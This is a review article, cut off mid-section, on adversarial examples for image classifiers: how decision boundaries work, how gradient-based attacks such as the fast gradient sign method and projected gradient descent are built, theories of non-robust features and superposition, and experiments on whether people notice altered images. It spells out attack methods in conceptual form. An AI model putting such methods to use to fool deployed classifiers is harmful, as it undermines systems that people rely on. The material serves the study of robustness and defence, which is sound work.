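# Whether people can perceive the distinctions that models draw on adversarial and near-boundary inputs

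## Decision boundaries, adversarial examples and what human observers are asked

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered or built so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer. The best-known cases involve image classifiers, which are programs that name what a picture shows. In one case, a classifier labels a photograph of a panda "panda", but labels it "gibbon" once a faint, carefully computed pattern is added, though the two photographs look alike. Other adversarial images show nothing recognisable. For example, one looks like coloured television static, but a classifier labels it "robin" with near certainty.

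Researchers have known about adversarial examples in deep neural networks (the many-layered models behind modern image recognition) since 2013. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, judge that networks are still far less robust than human vision. Much of the research concerns security, but a smaller part examines whether people can see what in an altered picture changes the classifier's answer, and whether seeing enough of these pictures would help them predict what the classifier will do next. The experiments can look contradictory, partly because researchers have given people different tasks with different kinds of picture.

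### How a classifier draws a boundary

A classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has three brightness values per pixel (red, green and blue), or 150,528 numbers in total. Image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Researchers often divide by 255, so the values run from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/255.

The classifier multiplies, adds and transforms these numbers, layer after layer, using weights that a training algorithm has adjusted on many labelled examples. It produces one score for each class, so 1,000 scores for ImageNet, a photograph collection that many of the experiments use. The last step, softmax, raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which gives positive numbers that add up to 1. Researchers call these numbers probabilities or confidences, but the names somewhat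 overstate what they show. With two classes, a confidence of 99% means only that one score exceeds the other by about 4.6.

Every possible picture can be treated as a point in a space with 150,528 dimensions. The classifier's answer is the class with the highest score, so the space is divided into regions, one or more for each class. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where two classes tie for the top score and the answer changes from one to the other. An input is near-boundary if a small change would switch the answer, or if the top two classes score almost equally. An adversarial example can meet the first condition without meeting the second. The classifier can label the panda with high confidence even though a tiny change to the image would switch the answer, because the scores change very steeply in certain directions.

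The distance from an input to the boundary is its margin, though some papers use the word for the gap between the top two scores. *DeepFool* (2015) similarly defines a classifier's robustness at a given picture as the size of the smallest change that alters the label. In practice, nobody can compute this exactly for a deep network, as *Margin-Consistent Deep Subtyping of Invasive Lung Adenocarcinoma via Perturbation Fidelity* (2026) notes. Researchers instead report the smallest change their search found, so the true margin may be smaller.

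### Why many tiny changes add up

The simplest classifier has two classes and one weight per pixel value. It multiplies each value by its weight, adds the products, and chooses class A if the total is positive or class B if it is negative. Suppose there are 150,528 values, the weights are a mix of positive and negative numbers with an average absolute value of 0.01, and an attacker may change each pixel value by 1/255.

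The attacker raises every value that has a positive weight and lowers every value that has a negative one, so all the changes push the total the same way. Together they raise it by 150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255, or about 5.9, ignoring values that are already fully dark or bright and can't move in the needed direction. A picture with a score of −2.95, which softmax would turn into 5% for class A, now scores +2.95, or 95%.

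If a coin toss decides each sign instead, most of the changes cancel, and the typical net movement grows only with the square root of the number of values. That root is about 388, so the score moves by roughly 388 × 0.01 × 1/255, or 0.015. The confidence shifts by less than a tenth of a percentage point, even though each value changes by as much as in the attack. For random signs to have the same effect as the attack, each value would typically have to change by about 1.5, more than the whole range from dark to bright.

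Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, made this argument in general form. With n values, an average weight of size m and a change of ε per value, the score can grow by ε·m·n. On a model that told handwritten 3s from 7s, changes of 0.25 per value, on a scale from 0 to 1, raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. People can easily see a change that large and can still read the digits. But Goodfellow and his co-authors remarked that the added pattern does not look related to the difference between a 3 and a 7, so a person can see a change clearly without knowing how it affects the model.

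Deep networks show the same gap between aligned and random changes. In *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024) found small adversarial changes for 94.2% of the ImageNet pictures they gave to ResNet50. They then tried 2,000 random changes on each of those pictures, up to ten times as large as the adversarial change. Only 2.5% of the pictures had their label changed by any of these random changes. Random changes therefore reveal very little about how close a picture is to the decision boundary.

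The linear sum does not fully explain adversarial examples in deep networks, though. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that a picture and its adversarial version lie on different linear pieces of the network's function, and that the function bends more often in the attack direction than in a random one. The sum shows how imperceptible steps can accumulate, but not why training produces weights that line up with patterns people do not see. Explanations for that are theoretical, and much of the theory concerns the difference between robust and non-robust features.

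### Searching for the boundary with gradients

In the linear case, the attacker can read the right sign for each pixel change from the weights. A deep network has no single weight per pixel, so the attacker uses the gradient as a local substitute. The gradient is a list of 150,528 numbers, each of which gives how fast the network's loss would rise if one pixel value rose slightly. The loss measures error and is large when the network gives the true class a low probability. Training algorithms already compute gradients to adjust the weights, whereas an attacker holds the weights fixed and uses the gradient to adjust the picture.

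The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and his co-authors introduced, does this in a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient of the loss at x)

Here x is the picture and ε is the allowed change per value. The method uses only the sign of each gradient entry and changes every value by the full ε. It produced the pattern in the panda photograph with an ε of 0.007 on the attacked network's internal scale, which is about one step in 255.

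A single large step relies on the gradient staying valid the whole way, and in a curved function it doesn't. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, took many small steps instead. They changed each value by one unit out of 255, recomputed the gradient, and repeated, pulling back any value that had strayed more than ε from the original. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treated this as a case of projected gradient descent:

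next x = Π(current x + α · sign(gradient of the loss at current x))

The step size is α, and Π is the projection, which moves a point back to the nearest point in the allowed set. The search increases the loss, but it is called "descent" because it can be written as decreasing the negative of the loss. They also started the search from random points in the allowed set, up to 100,000 for a single picture, and the final losses clustered tightly. They took this as evidence that no attack using gradients alone would do much better, though it doesn't prove that. An attack can also fail, and Kurakin and his co-authors warn that none of their methods guarantees a wrong answer.

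An attacker can also lower the loss for one chosen wrong class, which makes the attack targeted. Targeted attacks matter for experiments on people because researchers can test whether participants also see the chosen class in the picture.

Mądry's group then used the search for defence. At each step of training, they replaced the training pictures with the worst versions the search could find. This is called adversarial training, and it produces a robust model, whereas a standard model is trained only on ordinary pictures. Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that a model still classifies correctly under attack. The measured figure is an upper bound because a stronger attack may exist. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists four high-performing robust ImageNet classifiers. They score between 71% and 80% on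 unaltered pictures, and between 42% and 62% when an attacker may change each pixel value by up to 4/255.

### How large a small change is

The "4/255" is a perturbation budget, the largest change an attacker may make to an input. Its meaning depends on the norm, which is the way the size of the change is measured. The two most common are the maximum norm, which is the largest change to any single value, and the Euclidean norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

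A limit on the maximum norm also limits the Euclidean norm. If no value changes by more than ε, the Euclidean length of the change is at most ε times the square root of the number of values. For 8/255 on a picture with 150,528 values, that gives 0.0314 × 388, or about 12. But a Euclidean limit of about 12 does not keep the change to each value small. An attacker could use it all to turn one square of 7 by 7 pixels from black to white and leave the rest of the picture unchanged. That square and a faint haze over the whole picture can have the same Euclidean length, but people would not find them equally visible. The length also depends on picture size. On a thumbnail of 32 by 32 pixels, a limit of 8/255 per value gives a length of at most 1.7.

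Some attacks limit a third measure, the number of values changed. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) altered an average of 4.02% of the values in pictures of handwritten digits and could make a model classify 97% of the pictures as a chosen wrong digit.

Perturbation budgets do not measure visibility, though readers often take them that way. In *RAID* (2025), a test set for programs that detect AI-generated images, the attacked images averaged 0.85 at a budget of 8/255, 0.63 at 16/255 and 0.47 at 32/255 on a structural similarity index that equals 1 for identical pictures. The paper does not call any of them imperceptible. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, chose a budget of 32 because it was large enough to notice. They also point out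 that the definition of an adversarial example requires neither invisibility nor disagreement with human judgment. If it required either, an adversarial example for humans would be impossible by definition.

| Largest change per value, out of 255 | Source | Description of visibility |
|---|---|---|
| about 1 | Goodfellow and colleagues | imperceptibly small |
| 8 | *RAID* | lowest measured distortion, no claim of invisibility |
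| up to 16 | Kurakin and colleagues | small noise, if people perceive it at all |
| 32 | Elsayed and colleagues | noticeable on a screen, but too small to change the class for an unhurried viewer |

### Four kinds of picture

The first studies used small perturbations. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change, measured by Euclidean distance, that would give a picture a chosen label while keeping every pixel value valid. The changes they found made AlexNet, the best-known image network of the time, label a range of photographs "ostrich", and they described the changes as imperceptible. On handwritten digits, adversarial changes with a typical size of about 0.06 per pixel left the models under attack with no correct answers. A model still got 51% of the digits right under random noise with a typical size of 1, which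 made them hardly readable.

Fooling images are made without starting from a picture of an object. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) made them with an evolutionary algorithm that repeatedly mutated pictures at random and kept those that raised a network's confidence in some class. One version mutated pixels independently and produced static. Another mutated a formula that draws the picture and produced regular patterns of stripes and blobs. Many of these patterns reached 99.99% confidence on AlexNet, and the paper calls them "completely unrecognizable to humans". Such pictures are not rare. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli started from random noise and followed the gradient until a network's confidence in a class passed 90%. For a standard ResNet-50, the resulting pictures varied along more than 130,000 of the 150,528 possible dimensions, compared with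 roughly 20 for real photographs of one class.

Local patches are easy for people to see. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) replaced a small part of the scene with a garish printed sticker, optimised over many pictures, positions, sizes and rotations so that it works almost anywhere. The network classified a photograph of a banana on a table as "banana" with 97% confidence, but as "toaster" with 99% confidence when the sticker was beside the banana.

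Synthesised boundary images are the newest of the four. Researchers make them by steering an image generator towards images on which classifiers are undecided or disagree. In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) steered the generator towards handwritten digits to which one model gives equal probabilities for, say, 3 and 7, or towards digits that one model confidently labels 3 and another confidently labels 7. Reznik's team used pairs of robust ImageNet models to make images of the second kind, which researchers call controversial stimuli. The generator keeps the images looking more or less like pictures of something, so people can at least say what they think they see.

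Early claims about what people can and cannot see involved very little testing of people. Researchers looked at their own images, printed some, and described them. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2018) noted that little work had checked the assumption. Nguyen and his co-authors qualified their own claim a few pages after making it, saying that people who are told a model labels a pattern a baseball can often find the red stitching.

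### Four questions that sound alike

Whether people "perceive" an adversarial change can mean at least four things, and an answer to one often says nothing about the others.

To test whether people can notice the change, the experimenter mixes altered and unaltered pictures and asks which are which. Some participants call everything altered, so the analysis needs both a hit rate and a false-alarm rate.

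Zhou and Firestone tested whether people can name the class that a model reports. They told participants about a machine that sometimes gives surprising answers, showed them pictures that had produced such answers, and asked them to guess the machine's answers.

Elsayed's group tested whether adversarial changes to a picture shift people's own judgment, without mentioning a machine to them. They flashed a picture for about 63 to 71 milliseconds, covered it with a scrambled pattern, and asked whether it had been, for example, a cat or a dog.

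A person's ability to predict a model's output after seeing explanations or examples is usually called simulatability. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) distinguishes forward simulation, in which a person predicts the model's output for a new input, from counterfactual simulation, in which the person sees an input and its output and predicts what happens after a stated change. The test needs a baseline from before the person has seen any explanation or example, because people can often guess a decent model's answers just by knowing the correct ones.

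The toaster sticker shows that several of these questions can have different answers. Anyone would notice the sticker, and many people could probably guess the label because it looks rather like a toaster, but presumably nobody would take the banana for a toaster. With the panda, people don't notice the change, so they fail at the later tasks too. Zhou and Firestone point out that such a change is often too small to alter any pixel as a monitor displays it. A person's failure to find the gibbon therefore reflects the limits of eyes and screens, and is hardly any evidence about how people sort objects into kinds.

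Recognizing the label a model gave an image is different from predicting whether the model will label an image correctly. Zhou and Firestone's participants knew that every picture they saw had produced a surprising answer. Someone who can pick out "jaguar" as the odd label for an altered daisy has not shown that they could look at a new daisy and predict whether the model would get it right. Anyone who hopes to supervise a model needs to make such predictions, and a label-guessing test does not measure that ability.

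### Forced choice, chance and foils

Most of these experiments use forced choice, in which participants must pick one of a fixed set of answers and may not say "I don't know", so that the effect of guessing can be measured. Someone who sees nothing useful and guesses at random will be right half the time with two options, 12.5% of the time with eight, and about 2% of the time with 48. Scores are meaningful only in relation to these chance levels. With two options, for example, a person who knows half of the answers and guesses the rest will score about 75%.

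An above-chance score shows that an effect exists but not how large it is, and the two are easy to confuse in large experiments. In one of Zhou and Firestone's tests, 185 participants each judged 48 pictures, for nearly 9,000 answers. If the answers were independent, even a score of 52% would differ reliably from chance.

The difficulty of the question depends on the foils, which are the wrong answers offered to participants. For example, AlexNet labels one orange-yellow blob "bagel". A participant can choose "bagel" over "pinwheel", a foil drawn at random from the other pictures' labels, by colour alone. Colour and roundness no longer help much when the foil is "pretzel", AlexNet's second choice for the blob, so the participant needs something closer to the distinction that the network draws. Zhou and Firestone ran both versions for this reason.

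Foils can also separate a perturbation's influence on judgment from its effect on accuracy. Elsayed's group included trials on which both options were wrong, such as an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" with only "cat" and "dog" to choose from. A drop in picture quality therefore cannot explain a preference for the label the picture was perturbed towards. If the perturbation has no effect on judgment, people should choose "dog" equally often for pictures perturbed towards "dog" and pictures perturbed towards "cat".

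Participants in a forced-choice task cannot report that a picture looks like nothing at all. Someone who would never have volunteered "bagel" still has to choose an answer. Zhou and Firestone concede that their participants probably did not recognise most of the pictures in the ordinary sense, and they compare the experience to seeing that a cloud looks like a dog without thinking that it is one.

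## Theories of why models use features that people do not see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the faint patterns attacks exploit are present in the data and do predict the class. Ordinary training does not favour ears and tails over a faint texture that predicts "cat" equally well, so the classifier learns to rely on both, while people see only the ears and tails. Most later theories build on this account or dispute it.

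### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns a picture into a number, such as a measure of how furry the picture looks. They work with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and rescale every feature so that it has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

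Here E is the average over the data. The feature is robustly useful if it still correlates with the label after an attacker has made the worst change δ that the perturbation budget allows:

E[minimum over allowed δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A useful, non-robust feature correlates with the label on ordinary pictures, but the correlation turns negative under attack.

Suppose furriness has a usefulness of 0.6, and an attacker can lower that by at most 0.1. Its usefulness stays at or above 0.5 under attack, so it is robust. A faint texture with a usefulness of 0.8 predicts the class better, but if the same perturbation budget lets an attacker lower that by 3, its usefulness can fall to −2.2, and it then points to the wrong class. Ordinary training takes account only of each feature's usefulness without an attack.

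These definitions don't involve people. A feature is non-robust if a change that is small by some norm can reverse it. Concluding that people cannot see the feature requires a further assumption.

### Learning from pictures that look mislabelled

To show that such features exist in real photographs, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which every label looks wrong:

1. They trained a standard ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes.
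2. For each training picture they chose a new class and ran 100 steps of a targeted attack towards it, with a Euclidean limit of 0.5. Spread evenly over the picture's 3,072 values, that is a little over 2/255 per value.
3. They labelled the altered picture with the new class. A dog altered towards "frog" still looks like a dog, but its label is now "frog".
4. They trained a new classifier from scratch on these pictures alone and tested it on unaltered pictures with their correct labels.

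The new classes were chosen either at random or by a fixed shift. With random choice, the visible content of a picture gives no information about its label. With a fixed shift, each class is replaced by the next one in the list, so all dogs are labelled "frog" and all frogs "horse". Both versions were repeated on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's animal classes into nine.

| Training pictures | Correct on CIFAR-10 | Correct on Restricted ImageNet |
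|---|---|---|
| unaltered, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| altered, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| altered, fixed shift of labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give about 10%. The fixed shift is the harder test because the visible shapes are misleading. A classifier that had learned the shape of a frog from this training set would call a real frog "horse". On CIFAR-10 the new classifier gave such a shifted answer only 16.2% of the time. A perturbation towards "frog" must therefore contain something that real frogs also have, or it would not help the classifier recognise them.

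Ilyas and colleagues also made the altered pictures with a robust model instead of a standard one. An attack of this size rarely changes a robust model's answer, so it should add little that a new classifier could learn. With the fixed label shift, the new classifier was right on 5.8% of CIFAR-10 test pictures and gave the shifted answer on 65.5%, because it had learned to match the visible shapes to the wrong labels.

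In a companion experiment, they removed non-robust features from the data by rebuilding each CIFAR-10 training picture to keep only what a robust model responds to. A classifier trained in the ordinary way on the rebuilt pictures scored 85.4% on unaltered pictures and 48.2% under attack with a Euclidean limit of 0.25. A classifier trained on the original pictures scored 4.5% under the same attack.

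All of this evidence is about classifiers. The claim that people cannot see the planted signal is inferred from the small perturbation budget and from looking at samples.

### Adversarial examples with nothing to learn from

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, proposed that the attack might also add faint traces of ordinary, robust features, and that the new classifier might learn from them. Goh found that they could account for at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy in the random-label version. This explanation works less well for the fixed shift, where faint frog features would have to outweigh full-strength dog features in the same picture.

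Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that an attack can succeed without any useful feature. The experiment attacked one ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 and used ten others trained from different random starting weights. Each step pushed the attacked network towards the wrong class and the other ten towards the correct one, which should remove any pattern that networks share. With each pixel value changed by at most 8/255, these perturbations fooled the attacked network 98.6% of the time but produced the same wrong answer in a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time. Perturbations from ordinary projected gradient descent carried over to a new network 52.1% of the time.

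Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-shift experiment with both kinds of perturbation. A classifier trained on the ordinary perturbations got 23.7% of normal test pictures right. One trained on the non-transferring perturbations got 2.5% right and gave the shifted answer 75.9% of the time, so it had learned nothing from them.

Such perturbations might come from fitting wrong labels, as they did in a toy task. Nakkiran trained a ResNet18 to tell all-black from all-white pictures, with slight pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. A simple classifier could withstand changes of 0.9 per pixel on this task, where black is −1 and white is +1. But once the ResNet18 fitted nearly all of the 10,000 training labels, including the wrong ones, changes of 0.01 changed its answer on almost every test picture. When training stopped after one pass through the data, the classifier was robust. The pictures contained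 no hidden signal that a person could have missed.

Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They added that the perturbations that did not transfer to other models also did not work as training data, which strengthens the link between transfer and useful features. Both sides seem right about what they showed, so the content of a perturbation depends on how someone searched for it.

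Even where the signal is real, it may be useful only to some learners. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) made pictures that kept only the robust or only the non-robust features of a supervised classifier. They trained networks on these pictures in four ways, three of which use no labels (for example, filling in hidden patches of a picture). They then measured how well a simple classifier performed using what each network had learned, as a fraction of the score with natural pictures. On CIFAR-10, the lowest of these four fractions was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are closer to shortcuts for one kind of training than to real properties of objects. Human vision does not learn from labels alone, which on this view may explain why people never picked these features up.

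### More features than dimensions

Other theories concern how a network represents features internally. A layer with n units produces n numbers for each picture, so its response is a point in n-dimensional space. Many researchers think a layer represents a feature, such as fur or a wheel, as a direction in this space. If there are at most n features, their directions can all be at right angles, so the presence of one feature doesn't affect the measurement of another.

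In superposition, a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so some of the directions that represent them must overlap. For instance, five features spread evenly around a plane are 72 degrees apart, so one feature at full strength causes a false reading of 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees) on each neighbour. These false readings, called interference, do little harm if most features are absent from most pictures, because few features then occur at once and the network can learn a threshold that suppresses the false readings.

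An attacker can make many unrelated features occur at once. Suppose the direction for "dog" overlaps by 0.1 with each of 400 unrelated features, and the attacker raises each of those by 0.01. Each one adds only 0.001 to the dog reading, but together they falsely add 0.4. If every feature has its own separate pattern in the picture, the whole change has a Euclidean length of 0.01 × √400, or 0.2. Raising the dog feature itself by 0.4 would take a change twice as long. The smaller change consists of faint traces of the 400 unrelated features and would probably look like noise.

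*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) introduced this explanation and reported that small networks became more than three times as vulnerable as superposition formed, but was tentative about whether the result extends to real models. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, took the explanation further, using small networks trained to compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. When the features were made rarer, the networks stored more of them and became easier to attack, apart from a dip in vulnerability where features sat in opposite pairs. Conversely, adversarial training left the networks with fewer features per dimension.

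Gorton and Lewis could not set the amount of superposition in a real network, so their evidence from ResNet18 is indirect. They trained sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that represent a layer's activity as a short list of active features. The autoencoders reproduced the activity of more robust versions of ResNet18 with smaller errors, which Gorton and Lewis read as a sign of less superposition. A many-step attack also raised the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351, as one would expect if attacks work by activating many features slightly. They acknowledge that they do not know how much of the vulnerability of real networks comes from superposition.

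In a simple enough network, the geometry predicts the attack itself. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, trained networks to report which of several classes had the most evidence in the input, after squeezing the evidence through a layer with fewer dimensions than classes. To move the answer from class j to class k, the best attack changes each input in proportion to

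v · (w_k − w_j)

where v is the direction in which that input moves the squeezed layer, and w_j and w_k are the directions from which the network reads the two classes. An input that has nothing to do with either class still gets a push if its direction happens to overlap with theirs. Perturbations found by projected gradient descent matched this prediction with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match and random directions scored 0. When the layer had a dimension for every class, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example at all.

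Stevinson and colleagues also varied how often classes occurred together in the training data. When classes were independent, the arrangement of directions differed between networks, and 5% of attacks transferred from one network to another. When classes were strongly correlated, the arrangement was nearly the same across networks, and 98% of attacks transferred.

Stevinson and colleagues then tested vision transformers, a common type of image network, with a narrow layer before the output. An attack that turned "truck" into "car" also raised the score for "ship" and lowered it for "horse", as expected from the overlaps. For CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions for the ten classes, but only 0.16 when it had ten. They conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability.

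Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that adversarial training does not always reduce superposition, although it should if superposition were the whole explanation. They estimated the number of features in use from the activity of sparse autoencoders. Adversarial training up to doubled this number on two-class tasks and cut it by up to 60% on ten-class tasks. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, early layers lost up to half of their features while deep layers gained up to four times as many. These counts depend on the quality of the autoencoders, as do the ResNet18 results of Gorton and Lewis, so neither set of measurements is decisive.

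Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tried to combine the two accounts. Using the same kind of small network, with 100 features and 20 units, Elimadi fixed in advance which features were robust by multiplying 30 of them by 6.0 and the other 70 by 0.2. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of sparsity tested. At the two highest levels, the network with ordinary training kept all 100. Elimadi attributes the reduced superposition to adversarial training discarding non-robust features, which leaves the network fewer features to pack in.

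The match is exact partly because of the experiment's design. The network's penalty grows with the square of the error, so losing a strong feature adds about 900 times as much to the penalty as losing a weak one. "Non-robust" here means faint, and the network reconstructs its input rather than predicting classes. The experiment shows that the two accounts can fit together, but not that they do in networks trained on photographs.

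### Why attacks on robust models should look like something

In adversarial training, a feature helps the classifier only if it stays useful under the worst attack. The texture from the earlier example has a usefulness of 0.8 normally but −2.2 under attack, so a classifier does better to ignore it. An attacker then has to change the remaining features, which are by definition hard to shift with a small change to the input.

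Ilyas and colleagues analyzed two classes that form bell-shaped clouds of points with the same spread. The best ordinary classifier weights each direction by the difference between the class averages divided by the variance. Suppose the averages for ear length are +1 and −1, with a variance of 1, and those for a faint texture are +0.1 and −0.1, with a variance of 0.01. Ear length and texture predict the class equally well, since the averages are two standard deviations apart in both cases. But texture gets ten times the weight, so the gradient points almost entirely along the texture direction, about 79 degrees away from the line that joins the two class averages. Someone who follows this gradient to alter an input changes its texture and barely changes its ear length.

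Robust training roughly adds variance in every direction. If it adds 0.5 to both variances (a simplification of the actual formula), the weights become 0.67 for ears and 0.20 for texture, and the angle shrinks to about 11 degrees. The most efficient way to change the model's answer is now to change the ears, which a person would see.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) proved in *Feature Purification* that when a two-layer network is trained in the ordinary way on data built from a few patterns at a time, each unit's weights end up containing a small mixture of nearly all the patterns. This mixture barely responds to normal pictures, but a perturbation aligned with it has a large effect, and more training data does not remove it. Adversarial training mostly keeps the existing features and removes the mixture from them. Perturbations against the resulting network should then resemble the patterns. This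 differs from Elimadi's result, where whole features disappear, but both imply that people should find it easier to recognise something in attacks on robust models.

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) reported that the gradients of robust models line up with features that people notice, and that large perturbations computed from these models often make a picture look like an example of another class. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found the same effect with randomized smoothing, which makes a classifier robust by pooling its answers over many noisy copies of a picture. The effect therefore does not depend on adversarial training.

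More robustness does not always mean more legibility, though. In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023), the match between gradients and an independent estimate of the structure of natural images peaked at intermediate robustness and then declined. That comparison used an automatic measure of similarity. Testing whether perturbations from robust models sway human observers requires experiments on people.

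### What people should see on each account

If Ilyas and colleagues are right, a perturbation towards "frog" contains a real signal that people miss. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) suggests two possible reasons. The signal may be too faint or too fine for the eye, or people may be unable to take in a pattern spread over the whole picture. In the first case, increasing the contrast should help, and some people might then name the class. In the second, more contrast would only make a meaningless texture easier to see, but practice with feedback might still help. What people learned from one model's perturbations should then carry over to another model's, because the signal comes from the data.

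Perturbations like Nakkiran's should look meaningless no matter how much someone amplifies them. With practice, people might at best learn the quirks of one network, which would not help them with another.

Superposition predicts something in between. The traces may come from features that people would recognise individually, but amplifying the whole perturbation should produce a jumble in which the target class does not stand out. Researchers have averaged perturbations from many networks to recover visible features of the target. This should help if each network has its own pattern of interference, because the unrelated traces would cancel. It should help less if networks share the pattern, as the networks studied by Stevinson and colleagues largely did.

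None of these theories includes a model of human vision, so they cannot settle on their own what people perceive. The norms they use to measure changes ignore contrast, viewing time and the screen. The theories also allow different explanations for the same observation. Someone who sees nothing in an unamplified perturbation could be missing a real signal, looking at a jumble of traces, or looking at a pattern that means something to only one network. Amplifying the perturbation, giving people practice and testing transfer between models could help to separate these cases, but only in experiments with people.

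## Experiments on whether people notice that an input has been altered

The simplest way to find out what people see in an altered picture is to ask them whether it looks altered. Researchers have run such detection tests mostly to check whether the changes are imperceptible, as papers on attacks claim in passing. Researchers can also ask readers whether words in a text have been altered, but most detection studies use images.

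### Hits, false alarms and d′

The detection rate, or hit rate, is the share of altered pictures that participants flag as altered. It means little without the false-alarm rate, the share of unaltered pictures they flag, because participants who answer "altered" most of the time will have a high detection rate even if they can't tell altered pictures from unaltered ones.

In *Hide and Seek*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) tested a questionnaire on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Workers said that about half of the picture pairs were different, both when the two pictures were identical and when they had nothing in common. Without the identical pairs, these answers would have looked like a 50% detection rate. The researchers stopped using the platform and relied on computer science students instead.

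Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, separates the ability to tell pictures apart from the readiness to flag them. It assumes that each picture causes some amount of suspicion in the viewer. For unaltered pictures the amounts follow a bell curve, and for altered pictures they follow the same curve shifted upwards. The viewer says "altered" whenever the suspicion exceeds a personal cut-off. The sensitivity index d′ (read "d-prime") is the distance between the two curves in standard deviations:

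d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Someone who flags 84% of the altered pictures and 16% of the unaltered ones has a d′ of about 2. Someone who cannot tell them apart flags both at the same rate and has a d′ of 0, whether that rate is 5% or 95%.

In a study by Liu and colleagues, one group of students judged single pictures with nothing to compare them to. They flagged 67.9% of the altered pictures and 23.7% of the unaltered ones. The z values are 0.46 and −0.72, so d′ is about 1.18. A second group first saw three unaltered pictures from the same collection, and flagged 62.2% of the altered pictures and 12.5% of the unaltered ones. The z values are 0.31 and −1.15, so d′ is about 1.46. The reference pictures made people better at telling altered pictures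 from unaltered ones, even though the detection rate fell.

The d′ values weakly support the idea that attacks go unnoticed by people who don't know the data. People without references were worse at telling altered pictures from unaltered ones and more likely to flag either kind. The values are rough, since they pool 23 versions of 20 attacks, six picture collections and about 500 responses per group. Liu and colleagues noted that false alarms rose without references, but they took the higher detection rate as refuting the idea.

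False alarms matter even more when altered pictures are rare. If one picture in 1,000 is altered, an inspector with the second group's rates would flag about 200 unaltered pictures for every altered one they caught.

### One picture at a time

Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, recruited 330 people online to judge photographs of birds. Each person saw ten photographs in five versions, for 50 pictures in total. One version was unaltered, and the other four were altered by at most 1, 2, 4 and 8 out of 255 per pixel value. Beforehand, participants saw one example altered at 8/255 and one at 1/255, each beside an unaltered picture, so they knew the task could be hard.

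At 8/255 participants flagged more than 80% of the altered pictures, and at 4/255 they flagged a majority. They did poorly below that, and Redgrave and Czajka report that people almost always miss the smallest changes. Yet changes that small can make a standard classifier wrong nearly every time. In the same paper, a ResNet50 with ordinary training correctly named 73.7% of the unaltered birds, but only 0.15% under attack at 1/255.

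The 80% figure at the top of the range is harder to interpret. The paper plots the false-alarm rate on a chart without giving its value, so readers cannot calculate d′ exactly. Four out of five pictures were altered, so a participant who flagged every picture would have been right 80% of the time. Participants also saw several versions of the same bird and could have noticed that one was grainier than another, a comparison that an ordinary viewer of a single picture could not make.

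Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, tested whether people could identify pictures altered to mislead vision-language models, which take in images and answer in words. Participants labelled 25 altered and 25 unaltered pictures, in random order, as "perturbed" or "clean". At a perturbation limit of 16/255, they correctly labelled 42% of the altered pictures and 98% of the unaltered ones. At 8/255, they correctly labelled 27.4% of the altered pictures and 93.1% of the unaltered ones.

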